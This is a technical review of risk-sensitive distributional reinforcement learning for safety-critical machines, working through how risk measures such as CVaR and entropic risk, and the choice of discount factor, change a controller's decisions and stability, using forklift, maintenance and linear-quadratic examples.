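# Risk-sensitive distributional reinforcement learning and the discount factor in safety-critical control

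## Return distributions, risk measures and the discount factor

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most total reward, where each reward is a number received after an action. Because machines and their surroundings are partly random, the same behaviour earns a different total on each run, and the usual aim is to maximise the average total. In distributional reinforcement learning, the controller learns how probable each total is, which lets a designer also have it guard against the worst runs.

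The return is normally discounted, so a reward or an accident counts for less the later it comes. Moghimi, Coache and Ku point out in *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) that most work treats the discount factor as a fixed part of the problem or a setting to tune, and pays little attention to how it affects what the controller learns to do. This effect matters for a machine that can hurt someone, because the discount factor determines how much a late accident counts relative to an early one.

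### The decision problem

A Markov decision process models an agent that acts in steps, such as a driverless forklift in a warehouse. At each step the forklift is in some state (its position, its speed and the height of its load), takes an action (here, a choice of speed), receives a reward and moves to a new state. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) defines the process by the set of states, the set of actions, the probabilities of the next state given the present state and action, the probabilities of the reward, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the present state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward, so if worn tyres make a load more likely to tip, the state should include tyre wear. A policy gives an action, or a set of probabilities over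 actions, for every state.

The return G is the sum of all rewards from now on, each multiplied by its discount weight:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … = Σ γᵗRₜ

With γ = 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and they add up to 1/(1−γ) = 10. This sum is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards count. It is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. The horizon is only approximate because at γ = 0.99 the reward at step 100 still has a weight of 0.37, and the steps from there on account for 37% of the total weight.

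Moghimi and colleagues give several reasons for discounting: it expresses a preference for sooner over later rewards, allows for a run that may end at an unknown time, and reduces the error and variance that distant rewards bring into learning. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) makes the second reason precise by showing that discounting by a constant factor matches a belief that the agent faces a known, constant risk of stopping at every step. If a forklift has a 1% chance per step of permanently going out of service, the probability that it is still running after t steps is 0.99ᵗ, which equals the discount weight for γ = 0.99. The match holds only for the mean return. A forklift that earns 1 per step and never stops has a discounted return of exactly 100, whereas the undiscounted total of one that stops at random varies widely around a mean of 100.

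### Two speeds with the same mean

Suppose the forklift lifts its pallet at step 0, for no reward, and turns a corner at step 1. At full speed it earns 1 per step from the corner onwards, for as long as it runs, but in 5% of runs the load tips at the corner, which gives a reward of −100 and ends the run. At low speed the load never tips, and the forklift earns 0.45 per step from step 1. With γ = 0.9, the discount weights from step 1 onwards add up to 9, so a full-speed run in which the load stays on has a return of 9. A run in which the load tips has a return of −100 × 0.9 = −90. Every run at low speed has a return of 0.45 × 9 = 4.05. The mean return at full speed is 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × (−90), which is also 4.05.

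The return distribution gives the probability of each value the return can take under a given policy. At full speed, the return is 9 with probability 0.95 and −90 with probability 0.05; at low speed, it has only one possible value. A risk-neutral controller ranks policies only by mean return, so it has no basis for choosing between the two speeds. Marthe (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Planning in Markov Decision Processes*, studies a similar trade-off on an eight-by-four grid beside a cliff, where wind pushes the agent off its chosen direction 30% of the time. The path along the edge can earn more but often ends in a fall, while the longer path round the outside earns less and ends in a fall less often.

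A simulator can also predict mean returns correctly but misstate risk. Kastner and colleagues describe a problem with one state and two actions in which every policy has a mean return of 0. With γ = 1/2, always taking the second action gives returns spread evenly between −2 and 2. A simulator in which that action always returns 0 predicts every mean correctly, so a risk-neutral planner can use it safely. However, the worst tenth of returns average −1.8 in the real problem and 0 in the simulator. Kastner and colleagues prove that, in general, matching the means is enough only for objectives that depend on the mean alone.

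*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) emphasises that the return distribution describes the randomness in the machine's interaction with its environment, not uncertainty about what the environment is like. If nobody knows whether loads tip in 5% or 8% of runs, a distribution built on 5% does not widen to reflect that uncertainty.

### Risk measures

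Knowing the return distribution is not enough to choose a speed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a designer also needs a principled way to turn the distribution into one number that encodes the desired attitude to risk. A risk measure is a rule for doing this. Below, a higher value of the risk measure is always better.

Value at risk at level α is a quantile of the return, the value below which the worst fraction α of outcomes falls. At full speed the 10% value at risk is 9, because tipped loads make up only the lowest 5% of the distribution. By this measure full speed is better, 9 against 4.05, but value at risk ignores how bad the outcomes below the quantile are. At a level of exactly 5%, the result depends on the convention. Kastner and colleagues take the lowest return whose cumulative probability reaches α, which gives −90, while Marthe takes the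 lowest return whose cumulative probability exceeds α, which gives 9.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Kastner and colleagues write it as an average of quantiles, where F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile of the return:

CVaR_α(G) = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(u) du

The worst 10% of full-speed runs consists of the 5% that tip and another 5% that go well, so the 10% CVaR is (0.05 × (−90) + 0.05 × 9) / 0.10 = −40.5. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) attributes CVaR's popularity to the fine control it offers over the bad tail.

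Many texts, including Marthe's, define CVaR by a shorter formula, the mean of the return given that it is no higher than the value at risk. The two definitions agree when the return varies continuously, but they can differ greatly when it takes only a few distinct values, as it can for a machine that either works or fails. Here the 10% value at risk is 9 and no run has a return above 9, so the short formula averages over every run and gives 4.05. If an auditor finds this formula in a controller's code, the objective may be hiding a 5% chance of disaster.

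The entropic risk measure with coefficient β is −(1/β) log E[exp(−βG)]. The exponential gives low returns more weight, and increasingly so as β grows. For full speed and β = 0.01, the expectation is 0.95 × e^(−0.09) + 0.05 × e^(0.9) = 0.9912, and the entropic risk is −100 × log 0.9912 ≈ 0.88. At β = 0.05 it is −32.6. The measure approaches the mean as β approaches 0, and the worst possible return, −90, as β grows. For small β it is approximately the mean minus β/2 times the variance. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) uses this approximation to explain the measure, but it is poor for rare, large failures. The variance at full speed is about 466, so the approximation gives 1.72 at β = 0.01, about twice the true figure, and −7.6 at β = 0.05. The coefficient also depends on the units of reward, so a team that counts in pence instead of pounds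 must divide β by 100 to keep the same attitude to risk, whereas the level α of CVaR needs no such adjustment.

Spectral risk measures are weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. Equivalently, they average all the quantiles of the return, with weights that never increase from worst to best. One example is half the mean plus half the 10% CVaR, which gives the worst tenth of outcomes a weight density of 5.5 and the rest 0.5. Under this measure, the value of full speed is −18.2.

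| Measure | Full speed | Low speed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| 10% value at risk | 9 | 4.05 |
| 10% CVaR | −40.5 | 4.05 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.01 | 0.88 | 4.05 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.05 | −32.6 | 4.05 |
| Half mean, half 10% CVaR | −18.2 | 4.05 |

The optimized certainty equivalent is a family of risk measures that takes in the mean, CVaR and entropic risk. Each member has its own utility function u, and an offset η that the formula optimises:

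OCE_u(G) = max over η of { η + E[u(G − η)] }

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz interpret η as the amount the decision maker consumes today and u as the utility of what is left. The utility must be concave and non-decreasing, with u(0) = 0 and a slope around zero that is at least 1 on the left and at most 1 on the right. These conditions ensure that the measure never exceeds the mean, and that it equals the return when the return is certain. The measure is the mean when u(t) = t and entropic risk when u(t) = (1 − e^(−βt))/β. For CVaR, u(t) is t/α when t is negative and 0 otherwise. (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz print these two branches swapped, which would make the utility convex.) For full speed at α = 0.1, the best offset is η = 9, the value at risk, and the formula gives 9 + 0.05 × (−99)/0.1 = −40.5, as before.

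This family of risk measures can also be read as a mean under pessimistic probabilities plus a penalty for departing from the real ones. For 10% CVaR, the penalty is zero if no outcome becomes more than ten times as likely as it really is. Raising the chance of tipping from 5% to 50%, the most this limit allows, gives a mean of −40.5 at full speed. Entropic risk at β = 0.01 corresponds to a tipping chance of about 12%. This is perhaps the easiest way to explain a risk setting to someone who has to approve it.

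Notation in the literature varies enough to cause mistakes. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz write β for the discount factor and γ for risk aversion, and state CVaR as a loss, so lower is better. Marthe uses negative β for risk aversion. Applying a risk measure once, to the return of the whole run, is also substantively different from applying it afresh at every step. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) discusses how putting CVaR directly into distributional learning can lead a controller to depart from its earlier plan.

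The discount factor and the risk measure both affect which plan is best. Moghimi and colleagues give an example of a grid in which an agent commits to one of six targets, with later rewards at the farther ones. At γ = 0.8, a risk-neutral agent chooses the second target, which has an even chance of a reward of 70 or nothing. Under entropic risk with β = 0.5, the best target is the third, with a reward of 40 or 10, and with β = 1.5 it is the fourth, with a certain reward of 20. With the same rewards, raising γ above about 0.96 makes the risk-neutral agent choose the fifth target, which has a reward of 70 or 20.

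### Where the field came from

Richard Bellman, who founded the theory of Markov decision processes, wrote in 1957 that the accepted idea was "to use some average of the possible outcomes" as the value of a policy. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz date the risk-sensitive branch to Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), which replaced the average with a measure based on exponential utility, now called the entropic risk measure. Jaquette's *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976) used the same utility in a criterion that accounted for time preference as well as risk. By then, operations researchers were also studying the distribution of the return itself; Bellemare and colleagues cite work from 1973, 1982 and 1988.

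Tetsuro Morimura and colleagues brought the idea into reinforcement learning in 2010, with a method that estimated return distributions without assuming their shape. A companion paper, *Parametric Return Density Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, fitted Gaussian and Laplace distributions to the return and used them to calculate risk criteria such as value at risk. Morimura and colleagues were concerned with risk because maximising the mean return does not necessarily avoid rare, large losses. In 2017, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos instead argued for learning the distribution because it makes learning itself better behaved. Their controller achieved state-of-the-art scores on a set of Atari games but still chose its actions by the mean return, so a distributional controller is not cautious unless it is also given a risk measure.

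### The designer's decisions

Someone building such a controller has to settle these matters, roughly in this order:

1. What a step is, what earns reward, and what a failure costs. The −100 for a tipped load is a judgement about pallets and people, and every later figure depends on it.
2. The discount factor, which has to suit the time that can pass between a bad action and the damage it does.
3. The risk measure and its level, and whether it applies to the whole run or afresh at each step.
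4. How the controller represents and learns the return distribution, and whether it does so finely enough for rare failures to show up.
5. How the controller picks actions from that distribution, so that it pursues the chosen measure and not a near relative of it.
6. Which harms need a limit of their own, in the form of a cost budget that no amount of reward can buy back.
7. How to test the result, including a count of failures in real units, without any discount.

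## Working out what the discount factor does to the tail

Changing the discount factor changes the mean of the return, its spread and its worst outcomes by different proportions. Those proportions depend on what goes wrong in the machine. Noise that varies from step to step has a very different effect from a fault that lasts.

### Noise that averages out

Suppose each reward has mean μ and variance σ² and is independent of all the others. The mean return is μ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = μ/(1−γ). Multiplying a reward by its weight γᵗ multiplies its variance by γ²ᵗ, and the variances of independent quantities add up, so the variance of the return is σ²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ²/(1−γ²). Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative spread:

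(σ/μ) × √((1−γ)/(1+γ))

For a machine with μ = σ = 1, increasing γ from 0.9 to 0.999 raises the mean return from 10 to 1,000 but the standard deviation only from 2.3 to 22.4, because good and bad steps cancel out over a longer horizon. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, so does the return, and its 10% CVaR is the mean minus 1.755 standard deviations. This is 6.0 (60% of the mean) at γ = 0.9 and 961 (96% of the mean) at γ = 0.999. With a long horizon, this sort of noise rarely makes a risk-averse controller choose differently from a risk-neutral one.

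The variance also has a shorter horizon than the mean. Its weights add up to 1/(1−γ²), or about 50 steps at γ = 0.99, compared with 100 for the mean.

### Faults that last

Real machines seldom produce independent rewards, since a worn bearing that slows the machine at one step will probably slow it at the next. The variance of the return then follows a recursion much like the one for the mean. *A Scheme for Dynamic Risk-Sensitive Sequential Decision Making* (2019) sets out the two together, using a formula by Sobel for a fixed policy whose reward r depends only on the state:

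v = r + γPv

ψ = θ + γ²Pψ

Here P is the matrix of transition probabilities, v lists the mean return from each state, and ψ lists the variance. The term θ is the variance from the next transition alone, equal to γ² times the variance of v at the next state. *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2017) equivalently describes the variance of a discounted Markov chain as a mean discounted return with discount factor γ² and a different reward function.

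The recursion shows why some risks do not average out. With independent noise, θ stays close to σ² however long the horizon is. But a transition into a lasting fault lowers the value of every later step, so the drop in v grows with the effective horizon, and θ grows with the square of that horizon.

The table compares the relative spread for four sources of randomness. In the first three, the standard deviation of a single reward equals its mean. For correlated noise, the correlation between two rewards k steps apart is 0.99ᵏ, which multiplies the variance for independent noise by (1 + 0.99γ)/(1 − 0.99γ). A lifelong fault sets a machine's reward level at the start of the run, and the level then stays the same. In the last column, the machine earns 1 per step and has a 0.1% chance per step of breaking down permanently.

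| γ | Independent noise | Correlated noise | Lifelong fault | Permanent breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.229 | 0.956 | 1 | 0.065 |
| 0.99 | 0.071 | 0.707 | 1 | 0.217 |
| 0.999 | 0.022 | 0.301 | 1 | 0.577 |

Correlated noise averages out only when the effective horizon is much longer than the roughly 100 steps over which the correlation lasts. A fault that lasts the whole run never averages out, because it affects every step in the same way. The relative spread from breakdowns increases with γ and approaches 1. At γ = 0.9, the average working life of 1,000 steps is much longer than the effective horizon, so breakdown risk barely affects the return distribution, and the relative spread from independent noise is 3.5 times that from breakdowns. At γ = 0.999, the relative spread from breakdowns is about 26 times that from independent noise.

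### As the discount factor approaches 1

Gerber (1971), in *The Discounted Central Limit Theorem and its Berry-Esseen Analogue*, proved that a centred and rescaled discounted sum of independent payments approaches a normal distribution as γ approaches 1. *A Central Limit Theorem for Present Values of Discounted Cash Flows* extends the idea to payments at random times, as in models of equipment replacement. For dependent rewards, *Normality-Guided Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2022) uses a central limit theorem for Markov chains to argue that returns are close to normal in some control tasks. The variance in that theorem includes twice the covariances between steps, so it is 199 times as large for the correlated noise above as for independent noise. The theorem requires the effect of the chain's starting state to fade over time, so it does not cover lifelong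 faults.

Even where a normal limit exists, the tail may be far from it at the discount factors that designers use. Gerber's theorem also bounds the largest error in any cumulative probability. *A quantitative discounted central limit theorem using the Fourier metric* (2018) restates this bound as 5.4 times √(1−γ) times the ratio E|R−μ|³/σ³, which is never below 1. At γ = 0.99 the bound is therefore at least 0.54, which is much too loose to justify a normal approximation for a 10% tail. For an event with a one in 1,000 chance per step, the ratio is about 32 and the bound is 17, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The true error may be far smaller than the bound, but it is still large for rare failures. At γ = 0.99 such an event happens about once in ten effective horizons, so most runs have no failure early enough to matter and a few have a heavy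 loss.

At γ = 1 there is usually no return distribution to learn. Kaya, Pourghani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quotient-Categorical Representations for Bellman-Compatible Average-Reward Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that even if we subtract the long-run average from every reward, the sum's fluctuations keep growing with the length of the run and generally have no limiting distribution.

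One remedy is to multiply the return by 1−γ, which turns it into a weighted average reward per step. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz use this rescaling to link the mean discounted return to the long-run average reward. For independent noise, the rescaled return converges to μ as γ approaches 1, and so does its CVaR at every level. With normal rewards, however, the entropic risk of the return, multiplied by 1−γ, is μ − βσ²/(2(1+γ)), which tends to μ − βσ²/4 rather than μ. Applying the same measure to an undiscounted total of n rewards and dividing by n gives μ − βσ²/2. A controller at γ = 0.999 therefore applies only about half the risk penalty of the undiscounted criterion with the same β, because the discounted return has about half the variance of an undiscounted total over 1/(1−γ) steps. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) examines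 what happens to policies as discounting and risk sensitivity vanish.

*A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that without discounting, the natural thing to learn is the long-run distribution of the per-step reward, because its mean is the long-run average reward. But this distribution doesn't capture the order of events. A machine that slips on 5% of steps at random can have the same per-step distribution as one that spends 5% of its time in long faulty spells, although the second is much more likely to have a bad week. A designer who cares about the tail over a shift or a mission therefore still needs a horizon.

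### A repair now or a loss later

Suppose an inspector finds a worn hydraulic seal on a forklift. Replacing it now costs 8. Otherwise there is a 5% chance that it fails at step 200, at a cost of 100. The offer holds only while the forklift is open for service. (If the repair could wait at the same price, any γ below 1 would favour waiting until just before step 200.)

With losses counted as positive numbers, the 10% CVaR is the average loss over the worst 10% of runs. These are the 5% in which the seal fails, with a discounted loss of 100γ²⁰⁰, and another 5% in which it holds, so the CVaR is 50γ²⁰⁰. At γ = 0.99 this is 6.7, less than the loss of 8 from repairing, and the controller defers. At γ = 0.995 it is 18.3, and the controller repairs. The decision changes at γ ≈ 0.9909, where γ²⁰⁰ = 0.16, so raising γ by less than 0.001 from the common setting of 0.99 reverses it. A risk-neutral controller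 defers at every γ, because the mean loss from deferring is 5γ²⁰⁰, which is never more than 5.

| γ | Weight at step 200 | 10% CVaR of the loss | 5% CVaR of the loss | Repairs if α is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.9 | 1.8 | never repairs |
| 0.99 | 0.134 | 6.7 | 13.4 | 8.4% |
| 0.995 | 0.367 | 18.3 | 36.7 | 22.9% |
| 0.999 | 0.819 | 40.9 | 81.9 | 51.2% |

At γ = 0.99, tightening the risk level α from 10% to 5% raises the CVaR to 13.4 and leads to a repair, just as raising γ does. But a lower α can only partly make up for a lower γ. The seal already fails in every one of the worst 5% of runs, so lowering α further cannot raise the CVaR above 100γ²⁰⁰. When γ is below about 0.9874, that limit is under 8, and the controller defers the repair even if it considers only the worst possible outcome. Moghimi and colleagues warn more generally that with γ below 1, an agent's actions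 may be unable to alter the return distribution over long timescales. They also note that moving γ close to 1 can make training slow and unstable.

The example also shows that judging the tail from the variance can be dangerous. *A Scheme for Dynamic Risk-Sensitive Sequential Decision Making* holds that the return variance is enough to evaluate every risk measure that depends only on the distribution. This works when the return is close to normal. At γ = 0.99, the discounted loss from the seal has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 2.9. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a 5% CVaR of 6.7, half the true value. A controller using this approximation would reject a repair that is justified at its own risk level.

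### Weights and survival chances

So far γ has been a weight on later rewards. Under the survival reading, it is the probability of surviving each step, and later rewards keep their full value. *Death and Discounting* (Shwartz, 2021) describes discounted cost as the cost of a process with a finite, random duration. The number of steps N has the geometric distribution P(N = n) = (1−γ)γⁿ⁻¹, which Kaya and colleagues also use to stop their returns.

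The two readings agree on the mean, but their tails can be very different. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, the discounted return is exactly 10 in every run, so its 10% CVaR is also 10. Under the survival reading, the total has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 9.5. One run in ten ends after a single step, so the 10% CVaR is 1. Noise also no longer averages out. If rewards are independent with μ = σ, the standard deviation of the total equals its mean at every γ.

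Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, illustrate this with entropic risk in a one-state MDP with a reward of −0.2 per step and γ = 0.9. The discounted return is −2 at every level of risk aversion. If γ is instead the probability of continuing after each step, the entropic risk of the undiscounted total is −2.7 at β = 0.25 and −6.1 at β = 0.5. It is finite only while γe^(−βr) is below 1, where r is the reward per step, which here means β below about 0.53. Above that, the small chance of a very long run makes the value minus infinity. Applying CVaR afresh at every step can also make the value unbounded below. Su and colleagues prove that this happens with a reward of −1 per step if the probability of continuing is at least the CVaR level α.

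The sign of the rewards therefore matters much more under the survival reading. The worst runs are those that end early if each step's reward is positive, and those that last longest if it is negative.

In the maintenance example, treating γ = 0.99 as a survival chance means that the forklift reaches step 200 with probability 0.134, and the full loss of 100 occurs with probability 0.67%. The 10% and 5% CVaRs are 6.7 and 13.4, the same as before, but the 1% CVaR is 67, whereas it cannot exceed 13.4 when γ is a weight. At γ = 0.98, the discounting controller never repairs, but a controller that treats γ as a survival chance repairs for any α below 1.1%. Discounting shrinks a late loss, and no choice of α can reverse that. Treating γ as a survival chance makes the loss rarer without shrinking it, so a small enough α still gives it heavy weight.

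Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, use the geometric distribution differently. They draw one moment of the run at random, with probability (1−γ)γᵗ for step t, apply the risk measure to the reward at that moment, and multiply the result by 1/(1−γ). They aim to guard against bad moments within a run as well as bad runs, but the method can discourage planned maintenance. At γ = 0.99 and α = 10%, deferring the repair still has a CVaR of 6.7, but the CVaR of the certain payment of 8 rises to 80, because that payment is also a rare bad moment in a long run. The controller repairs only if α is below about 0.08%.

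Reading γ as a survival chance suits a hazard that ends the run at a steady rate whatever the machine does, such as a site closing or a customer cancelling a contract. Su and colleagues build such an event into the model by multiplying every transition probability by γ, sending the remaining probability, 1−γ, to a final state with no further rewards, and removing the discount. If either of two independent events can end the run, γ is the product of their survival chances. Adding two objectives with different discount factors is not equivalent, since Shwartz shows that the sum generally describes a process with partial information, not one with several time scales.

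*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) cautions that a constant γ may misrepresent the chance of stopping if that chance depends on the machine's state or actions, as it does for tipping over or draining a battery. Such hazards belong in the transition probabilities, with a failed state that the machine cannot leave. Discounting suits costs that matter less when they come later, such as a repair bill that the owner can postpone while the money earns interest. It is much harder to justify for injuries, particularly because 200 steps may last a few seconds or most of a year, depending on the control rate.

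The survival reading also helps an auditor interpret a discounted failure probability. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) treats unsafe states as permanent and averages the probability of staying safe for h steps over all h, with weights (1−γ)γʰ. One minus this average is the chance that the machine fails before a random stopping time. For the machine with a 0.1% chance of breakdown per step, that chance is 9% at γ = 0.99, although 63% of such machines break down within 1,000 steps.

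## Setting the discount factor for a physical process

The hazards of a machine develop over seconds or hours, but γ applies once per control step. It is therefore easier to choose a time constant T, the time in which a reward's weight falls to 37%, and convert it:

γ = exp(−Δt/T)

A controller with discount factor γ and control interval Δt has the time constant T = −Δt/log γ. For T = 5 s, γ is 0.980 at 10 Hz and 0.998 at 100 Hz. The effective horizon is about 50 steps at 10 Hz and 500 steps at 100 Hz, which is 5 seconds in both cases.

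Some papers define the discount weight as a function of time. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) uses exp(−t/τ), so its τ is T. *Computing stabilizing feedback gains for stochastic linear systems via policy iteration method* (Zhang and Jia, 2025) uses exp(−2αt), so T is 1/(2α). It calls α the discount factor, although a larger α means heavier discounting.

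### Changing the control rate

Suppose a team upgrades a forklift's controller from 10 Hz to 100 Hz and leaves γ at 0.98. The time constant drops from 5 seconds to 0.5 seconds. If a sharp turn makes the load tip 3 seconds later, discounting reduces a tipping penalty of −100 to −55 at the time of the turn at 10 Hz, and to −0.23 at 100 Hz. The upgraded controller therefore has almost no incentive to avoid the turn, even though the reward and the risk level are unchanged.

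Rewards that accrue continuously should also be converted, to a rate multiplied by Δt, but one-off penalties should stay as they are. If the forklift earns a reward of 1 per step at both control rates and the team corrects only γ, the value of uninterrupted work rises from about 50 to about 500. The penalty for tipping stays the same size, so it drops from twice the value of uninterrupted work to a fifth of it.

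### Telling actions apart

Even when γ is converted correctly, a single poor action at 100 Hz barely changes the return because it lasts only a hundredth of a second. *Boundary-aware Reinforcement Learning for Hypercube State Spaces via Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2026) cites a 2019 finding that Q-learning, which learns the mean return of each action, can be highly sensitive to the step length. Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024), in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, proved that distributional learners have a similar weakness. The difference between two actions' mean returns shrinks in proportion to the control interval h. The distance between their return distributions also shrinks to zero, but it can shrink as slowly as √h. If h is made 100 times shorter, the difference in means becomes 100 times smaller, while the distance between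 the distributions may become only 10 times smaller.

In one of their examples, a point on a line either stays still or drifts at 10 units of distance per unit of time with random jitter. The reward is the point's position, and a run lasts 10 time units. Ignoring discounting, moving for one interval of length h and then staying still adds about 100h to the mean return, with a standard deviation of about 10√h. At h = 0.1, the mean gain is 10 and the standard deviation is 3.2. At h = 0.001, they are 0.1 and 0.32, so the noise is about three times the effect the learner has to detect.

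An older remedy divides the difference in mean return by h. This keeps the difference from vanishing as h shrinks, but applying it to a whole distribution makes the spread grow without limit. Wiltzer and colleagues instead subtract the quantiles of the current policy's return from those of each action's return, and divide by √h. The spread then stays roughly constant, and differences in the mean still shrink, though more slowly. CVaR ranks the actions as before, because it is an average of quantiles and the subtraction shifts every action's score by the same amount. Entropic risk is not an average of quantiles, so its ranking is not guaranteed to stay the same.

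In a simulated option-trading task, with dynamics fitted to ten stocks, this method earned the highest mean return at all but the two lowest control rates. It also beat a standard quantile learner at 35 Hz when both chose actions by CVaR. The theory assumes smoothly varying random motion and rewards that do not depend on the action, so it does not cover machines that collide with objects or are penalized for control effort.

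Later work has made less progress on choosing actions. Alhosh, Wiltzer and Meger (2025), in *Tractable Representations for Convergent Approximation of Distributional HJB Equations*, prove that quantiles can approximate the equation that return distributions obey in continuous time, but only for a fixed policy. *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that choosing actions at random can introduce a bias that depends on the sampling rate. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) reports that standard discrete-time methods performed worse when step lengths varied, while an update derived in continuous time remained effective. If a machine's control interval fluctuates, the designer should at least use the measured interval in exp(−Δt/T). It also helps to run the learned controller no faster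 than the task needs and have a conventional lower-level control loop make the fast corrections.

### When the best controller is unstable

A controller can minimise its discounted cost exactly and still let the machine run away. Take a plant whose deviation x from its set point grows by 20% per step unless the control input u corrects it:

x' = 1.2x + u, with cost 0.01x² + u² per step

This is a small case of the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard problem in control engineering with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The lowest achievable discounted cost from x has the form Px². The Bellman equation, which sets the cost of a state equal to the immediate cost plus the discounted cost of the next state, becomes

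P = 0.01 + 1.44γP/(1 + γP)

and the best controller multiplies the deviation by 1.2/(1 + γP) at each step. If this closed-loop factor is below 1, the deviation dies away. At γ = 0.8 the solution is P = 0.25, and the factor is exactly 1.

| γ | Best control input | Closed-loop factor | Deviation after 50 steps, from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.38x | 0.82 | 0.00004 |
| 0.9 | −0.30x | 0.90 | 0.005 |
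| 0.8 | −0.20x | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.7 | −0.10x | 1.10 | 114 |

At γ = 0.7 the effective horizon is 3.3 steps, and over so few steps, letting the deviation grow adds less to the discounted cost than correcting it does. The discounted cost stays finite because the squared deviation grows by 21% per step while its weight shrinks by 30%. You et al. prove that in continuous time, discounting gives the same optimal cost as an undiscounted problem with a more stable plant. In discrete time, the designer in effect solves for a plant with growth factor 1.2√γ, which is 1.004 at γ = 0.7. The resulting controller is therefore designed for a plant whose uncontrolled deviation grows by 0.4% per step, but the real plant's grows by 20%.

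Raising the control rate can cause the same failure. If the controller for this plant acts ten times as often but γ stays at 0.9 per step, the best controller multiplies the deviation by 1.19 over each original interval, which is hardly better than no control. Converting γ to 0.9^0.1 = 0.9895 brings this factor back to 0.90.

Stability also depends on the cost weights. At γ = 0.7, raising the weight on x² from 0.01 to anything above 0.046 makes the loop stable. Above γ = 0.833, any positive weight on x² stabilizes this plant.

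### Conditions for stability

If the designer knows the plant's matrices, the simplest test is to calculate the eigenvalues of the real closed loop, without the √γ. These play the role of the factor above. de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, study tests that use the optimal cost function instead, which suits a learner that has estimated this function. The standard test requires the immediate cost of a deviation to exceed (1−γ) times the total optimal cost. In the scalar example this means 0.01 > (1−γ)P, which holds only for γ above about 0.978, although the loop is stable for every γ above 0.8. Their relaxed test adds a term for the control input, here γ²P², to the left-hand side, and for this plant it gives exactly γ > 0.8.

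With more than one state, the relaxed test is sufficient but not necessary for stability. De Brusse and colleagues derive a test that is both. In their two-state example, the relaxed test certifies γ from 0.30 upwards, an earlier test certifies it only from 0.97 upwards, and the loop is unstable only for γ between 0.02 and 0.12. The plant is stable without control, so the optimal controller destabilises it at those values. Raising γ slightly can therefore destabilise the loop, even though a γ close enough to 1 always gives stability in this deterministic setting.

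If γ has to stay low, the designer can look for the stabilising controller closest to the optimal one. This raised the discounted cost by less than 0.1% in the two-state example, but in the scalar example at γ = 0.7 every stabilising controller has a discounted cost at least 27% above the optimum. Zhang and Jia use heavy discounting only as a starting point. In their example, the optimal controller for T ≈ 0.017 time units fails to stabilise the plant, so their algorithm lengthens T in stages and improves the controller at each stage. Each increase is small enough that the current controller remains valid for the next problem. The algorithm ends with a stabilising controller for the undiscounted problem.

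A learner can also find the wrong solution to the Bellman equation. You et al. show that for a linear plant with n state variables, the equation typically has at least (2n choose n) solutions, which is 6 for two variables and 924 for six. At most one of them gives a stable loop. In the scalar example at γ = 0.9, the second solution is P = −0.03, with a closed-loop factor of 1.23. This solution is wrong because a total of non-negative costs cannot be negative, and You et al. propose a network that rules it out by outputting only positive costs.

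**Model error.** Most controllers learn or plan on a model that differs from the machine. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues, 2026) guarantees stability over an infinite horizon if B(1−γ) plus a penalty for model error is below 1. B bounds the ratio of the undiscounted optimal cost to the immediate cost of the deviation. For the scalar plant, B is 47, so even with a perfect model the guarantee needs γ above 0.979, which again is much stricter than necessary.

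Their inverted pendulum, with a control interval of 0.1 s, has B ≈ 9.6. Setting γ = 0.95 (T ≈ 2 s) uses 0.48 of the available margin of 1. But discounting also shrinks the effect of prediction errors, and on balance the guarantee holds under more model error at γ = 0.95 than at γ = 1. This compares two conservative bounds, not measured failure rates. The model error in the example is about 1.5 parts in a million and comes from numerical integration, so the result is little evidence about a robot with a poorly known payload.

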